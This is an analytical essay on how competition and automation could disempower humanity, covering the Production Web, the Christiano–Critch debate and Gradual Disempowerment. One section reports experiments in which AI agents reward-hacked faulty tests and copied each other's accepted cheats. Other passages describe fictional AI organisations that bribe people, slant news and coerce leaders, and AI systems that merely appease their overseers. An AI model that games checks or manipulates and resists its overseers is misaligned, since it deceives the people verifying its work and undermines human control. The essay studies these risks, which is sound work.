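Critch sees two complementary ways to prevent the Production Web. One is to ensure that all participants, human and artificial, strongly prefer that humanity not lose its place or die out. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what a tolerable level would be in any given industry.

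*TASRA* (2023), which Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, makes more specific proposals. It would regulate algorithms as strictly as food and drugs, and require companies to report how they use computing and communications resources, much as they already report how they use money. Because no single company may be able to see the overall pattern, one or more institutions would monitor what the paper calls "the algorithmic economy" and check whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it.

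Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, thinks that multipolar failure will most probably come from particular kinds of market failure, and that governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. In version 1a, cheap goods protect the companies from antitrust action because courts judge competition cases by consumer welfare. A different legal standard would remove that protection. But competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, and the companies in the story need to agree to slow down together, so governments would have to write the exceptions carefully.

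AI that doesn't resist correction would make most of these measures easier to carry out. An inspector would need only legal authority to order a factory to halt. But a country would first have to pass a law granting that authority, and the first country to do so might lose business to its neighbours.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

There is some experimental evidence that AI systems behave differently depending on what the systems around them do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents (each agent was one working session of a model). The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to explain what was wrong if they couldn't complete the task. An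 agent could therefore follow the rules and fail, or cheat, for example by writing a program that just returned the answer the faulty test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

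Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. When Vaid removed the sentence from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.

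Correction helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw these cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. When an honest teammate warned agents about a cheat, 20 percent of them cheated if it carried no mark, but 82 percent did if the file showed it as accepted.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the agents that weren't planted rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour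 cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

These results support part of Critch's argument. The model never changed, but it went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what its teammates had done and what the check had accepted. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this, and rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it.

But the spread depended heavily on the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A network of such agents would presumably have stopped the cheating before it spread. The habit was also weaker than the 94 percent suggests. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had come with an empty file. The difference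 nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about whole economies. Vaid's agents imitated each other but did not compete, so an honest agent lost no customers to a cheating one. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody depended on the cheating for food, so the people in charge could have ended it by repairing the test. The study also did not examine whether agents resist correction, which is different from breaking a rule.

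### The stories without resistance

As Critch wrote it, the Production Web includes some resistance. The facilities are well defended, and if the defences keep out the people who own the companies or govern the country, the machines are no longer accepting correction. The companies may also be managing their overseers, given the suggestion that they are "merely appeasing" humanity.

In version 1d, the fast version, a fictional company releases free software for creating decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which are programs that make deals and earn money without human managers. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year, three of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Along the way, DAOs run anonymous news sites,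 keep showing people articles that make the new economy look good, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. When a DAO negotiates worldwide nuclear disarmament, lethal drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to comply.

If the drones, the bribes and the slanted news go, so does most of the explanation for why governments fail to act in time. Officials in the story do become worried, and without interference they could order the DAOs to stop. What remains is the speed of events and the fact that people like free houses. (Critch's "Flash War" stories, in which automated systems for detecting attacks trigger annihilation, raise the problem of speed more sharply.)

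The DAOs do expose a gap in the premise, however, because a non-resisting AI yields to the people in charge of it, and a DAO may have nobody in charge. Alexander imagines an automated ride-hailing service that takes a small cut of each fare and offers it to anyone willing to supply computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to destroy the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. The software keeps running without resisting, because thousands of people find it useful and will break the law to keep it.

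*TASRA* retells the Production Web story with alternative endings. In the best case, people shut the companies down and then face decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. Humanity could recover from this catastrophe. In the worst case, humanity either fights a war with the automated companies or dies out before it can organise a defence. A war would involve AI systems resisting correction, which this section assumes they never do. Humanity could die out without such resistance, but only if people never agreed on a shutdown, even though the machines would accept one.

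Version 1c offers the best reason why attempts to close the production web might fail. Some people appeal to the government, but it could close the web only by waging civil war on the companies "and the people depending on them to survive". Even if every machine in the country is obedient, those people need the food that the companies produce, and they may vote, strike or take up arms to keep it coming. *TASRA* makes two comparisons that fit. People built the fossil fuel industry, but it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees.

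In version 1c without resistance, correction fails because people can't agree to act and can't live without what they would switch off. Both obstacles are serious, but the story hardly considers that a non-resisting AI accepts alteration as well as shutdown. Instead of closing the food factories, a government could order their AIs to keep producing food but leave the rivers and farmland alone, and they would obey. The order might raise food prices and drive some companies abroad, so it would face opposition, but it would not starve anyone overnight.

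For extinction to follow, people in every important country, including company owners and ministers, would have to keep rejecting such orders while their own water ran out. Delay could still be fatal if the damage became irreversible before it became obvious, and *TASRA* describes the change as too gradual to provoke a joint response. Still, if the AIs don't resist correction, a long and harmful dependence on machines is a much more believable outcome of the story than extinction. People might also survive with little influence over the economy that feeds them, which is a different ending from the one Critch wrote.

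Critch has since given another reason why people might never correct the AIs. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch predicts "industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually automate until they can sustain an economy without humans. Critch expects this to end in extinction because a growing and increasingly powerful part of humanity will be content to let it happen. This could happen even if the machines are perfectly obedient, because the people in charge see nothing to correct. Critch personally estimates a 44 percent chance that industrial dehumanization causes extinction, with the decisive period falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch thinks loss of control over AI is the more likely cause if extinction comes as early as 2035.

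Critch proposes strengthening industries that care for people, such as healthcare, so that powerful companies will always have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and well. The prediction fits the premise that every AI accepts correction better than any version of the Production Web does, but it depends on how people will feel about human extinction. Most would presumably object, so those who accept it would need enough power to overrule everyone else.

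## Is competitive pressure strong enough to push human interests out?

In Critch's stories, any company that puts people ahead of production loses out to its competitors. Christiano disputed this in the comments under Critch's 2021 essay. Both thought AI could destroy humanity and expected companies to automate heavily, but Christiano thought a company whose AI really served its owners could keep up with its rivals and still look after people, because looking after people costs so little. If he is right, competition alone can't cause the catastrophe in these stories, and the AI systems must also be misaligned.

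### Why would a company stop serving its owners?

Christiano asked why any company in the Production Web would aim to maximise production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do this to earn more for its shareholders, who could spend the proceeds as they liked. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not what happens to the output. People already trade with each other under similar pressure, and Christiano thinks most of what they make still ends up as things people want.

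The ending of the story raises the same problem, because the machines still get their factories and electricity while people run out of water and oxygen. An AI chief executive aligned with human owners would presumably work as hard to secure their water as the factory's power. Christiano wrote that, long before that point, it would explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help in avoiding it. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the systems in the stories aren't aligned with their own users, so they are examples of the ordinary alignment problem.

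One reader offered a partial answer that doesn't assume the AI is misaligned. Companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or ruining a rival that its shareholders have also invested in. An AI could therefore follow its instructions and still hurt the shareholders. But shareholders who noticed that the company was poisoning them could vote to stop it, and an AI that accepts correction would comply. People who own no shares would have to rely on the law.

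### Is alignment a matter of degree?

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas Critch meant how closely a system does what people want. Critch thought it unsafe to treat a number very near 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10^−44, which is practically zero, instead of the 1 you would get by rounding first. Similarly, many systems that are very nearly aligned might together produce a result that nobody wants.

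The arithmetic is right, but the comparison assumes that small losses compound and that nobody repairs them. If people restored the system after every thousand steps, the value would never fall below 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. AI that accepts correction makes such repairs possible, so Critch needs to explain why people would stop making them.

Critch's reason is that boards compete. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct whatever they dislike. Then they find that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to act without them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. In Critch's view, the AI is still highly aligned with the board,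 because it is following an order to go faster.

Christiano called this system misaligned. His central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include an AI that keeps its board "locally happy" while drifting further from what the directors really want, one that behaves well only when someone can check, and one that takes people's property and won't return it when they ask. On this view, an aligned AI could go a long time between meetings without turning against the board, much as a trustworthy employee doesn't start working against the company when the manager goes on holiday.

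Assuming that AI never resists correction settles only part of this dispute. A non-resisting AI returns the property when its owners ask, so they can't lose the company for good just by skipping meetings. But it may not pursue their real interests between meetings, so the drift that Christiano describes could still happen. His objection is therefore strongest against stories about well-aligned AI, while Critch's account is more plausible if the AI is obedient but only roughly aligned.

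Another participant thought the disagreement might mainly be about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a system that needs one is only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The amount of work also affects how strong competition has to be to make a company abandon check-ins. A company might keep doing quick ones under heavy pressure but drop laborious ones as soon as a rival did.

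Another comment described how two nearly aligned AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Each gives 90 percent of its weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources, and each has learned to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the only equilibrium is all-out competition for resources, the two systems make the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter doubted that very capable systems would do this, because an AI that planned by predicting what people would approve of would not choose such a strategy, and systems that bargained so badly would probably also be worse at acquiring resources.

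### The cost of saving less

Critch feared that entities whose only plan is to acquire more would win against those that also wanted something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano also made a quantitative argument that they would win very slowly. In his example, the world saves 99 percent of its income on average and one actor saves 95 percent. He wrote that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that actor's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

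He gave no derivation, and the answer depends on how saving turns into growth. The simplest assumption is that everyone earns the same return, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, and that the actor is small compared with the world. If the world economy grows by a factor G, the actor's wealth then grows by G^(0.95/0.99). The fraction of its original share that it keeps is

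G^(0.95/0.99) ÷ G ≈ G^(−0.04)

With G = 10,000, this is about 0.69, so the actor loses 31 percent of its share rather than half. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold for the actor to lose half. The loss is slow in both cases, and it is only relative to the rest of the economy. After 10,000-fold growth, the actor would be about 6,900 times as rich as at the start, and the 5 percent of its income that it spends would be about 345 times its entire original income.

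The result changes quickly if the handicap is larger. In the table below, an actor that grows at 8 percent a year while the world grows at 10 percent counts as growing 20 percent more slowly.

| How much more slowly the actor grows | Share it keeps after 10,000-fold world growth |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 91 percent |
| 4 percent (Christiano's example) | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 16 percent |
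| 50 percent | 1 percent |

People now save far less than 95 percent of their income. Christiano put the global rate at about 25 percent. If someone went on saving a quarter of their income while their rivals saved everything, they would keep only a thousandth of their original share after 10,000-fold growth. But few people would need to spend three quarters of an income that had grown so much. If they kept their spending at its original level and saved the rest, then on the same assumptions they would never fall below a quarter of their original share, because their spending would take up less and less of their income. This strongly supports Christiano's view that human needs are cheap, at least for people who own enough to live on the returns.

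However, he measures "slowly" by economic growth rather than in years. An economy that grows 10,000-fold doubles about 13 times. At 3 percent growth a year, this takes roughly three centuries, but if automated factories doubled the economy every year, it would take about 13 years.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, is less reassuring about the long run. Today, capital accumulation partly limits itself. Extra machines are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them, so returns fall and wages rise. This stops once machines can fully replace workers. Without shocks such as large wars, or a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were already rich at the time of the transition, saved the most, and invested for the highest long-run returns.

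The essay also predicts that the rich will keep earning higher returns than everyone else, partly because some investments are open only to them. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Differences in returns could matter more than Christiano's four-percentage-point difference in saving. Someone who saved as much as everyone else but earned a return one-fifth lower would keep only 16 percent of their original share after 10,000-fold growth. This supports Critch's claim that those who care most about accumulating will win in the end. But the winners in the essay are human investors and their heirs, so it explains how most people could lose out to a few, not how everyone could lose out to machines.

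### Looking after people on a cosmic scale

Christiano used an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman to show that preserving human values is only a small competitive disadvantage, even over very long periods. Two civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can wait to pursue their goal. They can also send out self-copying probes at close to the maximum speed, and use their resources to create happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

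The Eudaimonians' disadvantage is that their probes must carry the instructions. A probe already needs AI to guide it and enormous stores of astronomical and technical data, so the instructions might add one part in a billion to its storage. Because storage is only a small part of the probe, they might slow it by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind. That gap could matter in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited region within reach. The instructions would also be unlikely to change on the way, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

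Shulman's argument applies to a civilisation that already controls its machines and can plan for billions of years. Its probes can postpone happiness until the race is over, but living people need food and air in the meantime. Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but placed the danger much earlier, while powerful AI is still spreading and no one has secured a lasting position.

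### Where an early advantage might come from

Critch imagined two rival cultures that have very advanced AI and want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares more about efficiency. The subculture grows too gradually to alarm the leaders of either side, but it makes its culture faster and more productive. By the time that culture threatens to dominate the other, its leaders have too little power left to suppress the subculture, and the rival allows a similar one to grow so that it can keep up. The AI does what its owners want throughout, but those owners care little about whether humanity survives.

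Christiano asked why the subculture would be ahead. People who care about human flourishing can also buy efficient machines and invest most of their money. The subculture might gain an advantage by using AI that wasn't properly aligned, but Critch had specified that its AI was aligned with it. The subculture might also spend less on people alive now, but Christiano thought this advantage was far too small.

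Critch answered that people who want more influence will often find it easiest to copy the efficient subculture or invest in it, so its methods spread even among people who don't share its values. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once others were copying it, but this doesn't explain what made it worth copying in the first place.

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) describes a better candidate for the missing advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Managers have to monitor staff, employees protect their own careers, and departments hide information from each other. Eventually these costs cancel out the advantages,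 and the company stops growing. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all the costs of conflicting values would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some countries might therefore put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

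This argument doesn't depend on AI resisting correction, because the advantage comes from AI that serves one person faithfully. It also gives a plausible answer to Christiano's question, since a society with many owners and opinions would have disadvantages that a unified one avoided. But the winner would be a human leader, who might well want other people to live comfortably, so the argument gives more reason to fear for democracy than for human survival. A country also wouldn't gain a lasting lead this way if its rivals reorganised just as quickly.

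Critch argued that the parts of each society that maximise production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do, because they share a simple aim, and eventually overwhelm them. Christiano tested this with an imaginary pair of widget industries, one in the United States and one in China. For Critch to be right, the industries would have to cooperate on making widgets more effectively than the two countries could cooperate with each other, for example by sharing manufacturing secrets. But an American company that gave its secrets away would do worse than one that sold them for a good price, and selling them would also benefit the United States more. Similarly, a monopoly wouldn't normally supply another monopoly at cost, as one division of a company might supply another. Competition rewards companies that keep the gains for themselves, so it gives them no reason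 to promote widget production in general.

Christiano had asked for an example of cooperation that would let industries overwhelm their own societies. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. In his view, the parts of each company that were best at making such deals would then grow until they controlled it, and they would care less about humans than the company originally did, because speed and simplicity had helped them succeed. Such deals are plausible, and companies in different countries have often formed cartels. But a deal that makes both companies richer should also make their owners richer, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out. Nor are cheaper supplies enough to let an industry overwhelm its society.

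### What human control costs during the transition

The two sides argued at length but partly agreed. One reader concluded that Critch's story requires both a failure to coordinate and a failure of intent alignment, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. At the time, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race between cultures would cause human extinction this century, compared with about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. Shulman, who also joined the discussion, thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk, partly because governments would act once their AI had warned them.

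Christiano and Critch still disagreed about how much people slow an economy down by staying in charge of it. Food and housing would cost little compared with the output of an automated economy, but waiting for human decisions could slow growth a lot because people are so much slower than machines. If an automated company stopped for two days every fortnight while its directors reviewed its decisions, and so grew 14 percent more slowly, it would keep only about 27 percent of its share after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the machines kept working during the review and waited only before dangerous or irreversible steps, the company might lose almost nothing. Neither Christiano nor Critch had measurements of the slowdown, which would depend on the industry and on how well people designed the supervision.

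Taxes could make up for a small handicap. Christiano pointed out that they usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in his example. If capital earned 10 percent a year, the actor that saved 95 percent could hold its share steady with a yearly transfer worth 0.4 percent of its wealth, provided it saved the money. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem. Higher taxes now leave less to grow and be taxed later, just as cutting more wood now leaves less forest to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. A patient society would presumably tax such systems lightly at first, but it would then have to ensure it could still collect the tax decades later. Obedient machines would pay, but their owners might move them to a country with lower taxes. Christiano expected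 low-tax countries to gain ground even more slowly than high savers, and thought the effect would be far smaller than the property losses people typically suffer in wars.

War could also work against people who spend part of their wealth on human welfare. Christiano thought competition would most obviously cause harm through a war between blocs that save at different rates, or a race into space in which nobody's property is secure. Trammell and Patel think AI might make the world stable enough to end the shocks that used to break up great fortunes. That stability would favour the heaviest savers but would also protect everyone else from conquest. A country that grew 10 percent more slowly because it looked after its people would still have 40 percent of its original share after 10,000-fold growth, and could recover some of the rest through taxes and treaties. But it could lose everything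 within weeks if a neighbour had spent the same money on weapons.

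## Would people keep their power once economies and states no longer need their work?

Christiano's savers keep most of their wealth only if someone keeps protecting it. A share in a company is valuable because the company pays dividends, the courts enforce the owner's rights, and the government doesn't confiscate the proceeds. Companies and governments do these things partly because they need people's work. AI that could do all the work would remove that reason, even if every system stopped as soon as its operators told it to.

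*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the future in this way without any AI trying to seize power. AI would only have to keep improving while companies, governments and audiences kept choosing it over people because it did the job better or more cheaply.

### What makes institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
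2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence each other, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
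6. If they all drift, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has to exercise it deliberately. A government that plans to round up its opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists, police officers to make the arrests, and taxpayers to fund both. Any of these groups can spoil the plan by refusing or by working badly. If AI systems that never resist their operators did the clerical work and the policing, the government would only have to give the order, and the safeguard that human workers provide would be lost.

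Tom Davidson, who also studies how people might use AI to stage coups, has examined the argument system by system. He thinks its convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in control. He also doubts that handing decisions to AI always means losing control, because an AI that was wiser than its owner and shared the owner's aims could give the owner more control over events. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales likewise distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other.

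### People still own the machines

Most people now influence the economy as both workers and customers. In the United States, workers receive more than half of national income, and household spending makes up about two thirds of GDP. If machines did all the work, people who had lived on wages would have nothing to spend, and companies would have little reason to make what those people want. Output would go to whoever still had money, such as governments, wealthy owners, and automated companies buying chips and electricity.

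Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that the income would go to the humans who own the machines. The owners could let AI invest for them, much as investors now rely on fund managers. Even if the law allowed AI systems to earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. Competition might also push the wages down to the cost of the computing power the AI runs on, leaving it nothing to save. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead to AI owning property at all. Someone who wants to get rich can have an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the money. He therefore expects extreme inequality among humans, but thinks some of them would still have economic power.

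Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had already argued that ownership would not be enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics. They were in an ideal position to pay for the new factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures. Millidge gives several reasons why this could happen again:

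- The most valuable kinds of capital change. Factories replaced farmland, and computing power or AI systems could replace today's assets.
- Investors can't buy a slice of everything. An index fund holds established companies, but most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones.
- Owners can't tell how much a new venture will earn, so they can't charge it the full value of their capital. Landlords could do this to tenant farmers, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, but they couldn't do it to factory owners.
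- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and care more about it than someone who owns a little of everything.

Millidge says that even a small leak would eventually dilute the original owners. If 1 percent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, those newcomers are among the established owners in the next round, when another 1 percent leaks away. How much this matters depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a fixed part of the new wealth goes to newcomers, and everyone who already owns something divides the rest in proportion to what they have:

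| Part of new wealth that goes to newcomers | Original owners' share after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 94 percent |
| 10 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent |

If established owners lost 1 percent of their share of new value to others, the economy would have to double about 138 times before their share of total wealth halved. But Millidge thinks that established owners probably capture less than half of new value today, as they did during the Industrial Revolution, and at that rate their share would collapse quickly.

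However, the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were human. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the wealth has to go to AI systems that keep it for themselves. Millidge has such systems in mind. He advises against building AI that can support itself and pursue its own long-term aims, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build it. An AI that accepts correction normally has an owner, who can claim what it earns. One reader of the essay applied this to the aristocrats. If AI were strongly aligned and this didn't make it less competitive, the parallel would be aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital and also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The historical comparison then gives more reason to expect that some people will make new fortunes than that humans will own nothing.

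The comparison is a better warning for people with little capital. One of the paper's defenders noted that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, partly because of consumer protection laws. Another participant replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as humans, so they would concentrate wealth among the people legally allowed to invest. The very rich also tend to invest better. Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns from 1980 to 2010, and that the largest earned unusually high returns.

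Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on the state. When Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, another defender answered that a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit added that income collected in someone's name does not always give that person power. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs, and Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king can neither set the taxes nor spend them as he likes.

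Collecting the tax could also be difficult. Multinational companies already avoid tax by moving software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They propose a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It would be payable where customers use the AI rather than where its computers are, so companies could not avoid it by moving assets abroad. But the tax would apply only to final customers, so it would raise little from an economy in which machines mostly sold to other machines. They set that more extreme case aside, and urge governments to pass such taxes while governments still have an incentive to help their citizens.

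### Who decides what people want?

For most of history, a culture that made its members unable to work or raise children would have lost out to its neighbours. Once machines do the work, a culture could become much worse for people without becoming less productive. AI could also write most of the songs, jokes, sermons and political arguments, and provide much of the companionship. Davidson considers this argument about culture one of the best points in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

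Still, he thinks that people with money would decide which of these products succeed. AI might exploit psychological weaknesses, as some apps already do, but its victims would visibly do badly and lose status, and other people would copy those who were flourishing. People also have a strong instinct to stay alive, so they are unlikely to pay for a culture hostile to their survival.

Kulveit objected that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. People with hardly any money can influence people with a great deal of it. His example was right-wing American debate on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often have influence, even over billionaires. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. The owners could then correct those systems, but they would not necessarily want to. Companies that sell clickbait,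 for example, already have human owners, who make money from it.

Another commenter compared AI with Voltaire, whom the court of Louis XVI read even though his ideas threatened it. The commenter suggested that the courtiers would have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but had none. AI could supply one cheaply. Even if humans who favoured human control paid for only 1 percent of the world's AI-written content, that 1 percent could be about as entertaining as the rest, and readers might prefer it. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of content would determine what people believe. But AI could also cheaply produce witty flattery for people who had stopped paying attention to politics, and they might prefer that to a warning.

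### Governments that live on machine income

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that democracy spread because countries competed, and educating ordinary people and giving them a say in politics made a country richer and stronger in war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. When machines produce the goods and fight the wars, citizens become a cost to the state. If they live on a fixed amount of public money, each group also gains by persuading the government that others deserve less.

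Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest once they no longer need people's work. Most people today have jobs and can't block roads every day, but a state might not survive if 30 or 40 percent of the population had the time to do so. Governments now also have to let people move around freely so that they can get to work, and they would no longer have that reason. He thinks any party that won an election would face the same pressure from rival countries, so electing a different one might not change the policy.

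*Gradual Disempowerment* compares such governments with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for a fairly high standard of living but citizens can't vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would lose basic necessities, and Norway's example suggests that a country's initial institutions matter. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police.

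Davidson agrees that states could stop serving most of their citizens, but asks why the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen people might control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI was aligned, they would have truthful advisers, far more intelligent than any human, who could warn them that they were about to lose everything. They would be few enough to negotiate, and would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could sit in bunkers while their machines competed, then take control of whatever the machines had won.

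Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much such people control today. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution more than they direct it, and receives money and status in return. Institutions would align AI with their own interests, not with the wishes of whoever was nominally in charge. If a government's AI served the state in general, officials would merely approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight this.

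Another participant pointed out a weakness in his example of kings who reign without ruling. The English Parliament fought Charles I and beheaded him, and James II later lost his throne to a king who accepted limits on his power. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later kings gave up power peacefully after seeing what happened to those who refused. AI that never resists correction could not take power from anyone by force, so it could not do what Parliament did. Officials might still leave decisions to AI for so long that nobody remembered how to make them, but a minister who gave it an order would expect it to obey.

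But it would not always be clear whose order counted. If a ministry's AI answered to "the ministry", it might wait for approval from six committees, each with its own AI adviser, while the minister tried and failed to change a policy. The AI would not be resisting correction if the law gave the minister no authority to correct it alone. Davidson asks why the people involved wouldn't foresee this and rewrite the AI's instructions. They might, but the rules that stop a minister from acting alone also protect everyone else from the minister.

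"Gradual Disempowerment" puts more weight on the combined effect of the three systems than on any of them alone. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion, which helps them automate further. But Davidson asks why the systems wouldn't instead reinforce each other in people's favor, since all three start out serving people reasonably well. Wealthy citizens could fund media that served them, and well-informed voters could protect their wealth. One of the paper's co-authors replied that he was most worried that the idea of giving AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, would prevail, which could happen while people were still rich. This worried him more than governments failing to pay people an income. Davidson found this plausible, but thinks it is better described as competitive pressure to hand over power to misaligned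 AI.

### From a smaller share to no food

People could lose most of their influence and still live very well. If humans owned 1 percent of an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, they would be about 100 times as rich as they are now. This is relative disempowerment, and Millidge expects something like it to happen over decades or even centuries, with living standards probably rising above today's. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure basic needs, is a much stronger claim, and *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on it to argue that losing influence could lead to extinction.

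Duvenaud's scenario begins with a long, pleasant period in which nearly everything becomes cheap, people enjoy their luxury apartments, and nobody has much reason to take anything from them. After the machine economy has doubled enough times, it runs short of something basic, perhaps land or energy, and humans have to compete for it. If a family's income grew tenfold while the price of land grew a hundredfold, the family could buy far more electronics but only a tenth as much land. Food grown on that land would become more expensive too.

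In his scenario, the rest of society also begins to disapprove of the people living there. Ten or a hundred humans use an acre of land and its sunlight to keep their brains going, when the same resources could support perhaps millions of virtual beings whom others consider more deserving. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small income forever, and that supporting them would be very cheap. He mainly argues that they would be vulnerable.

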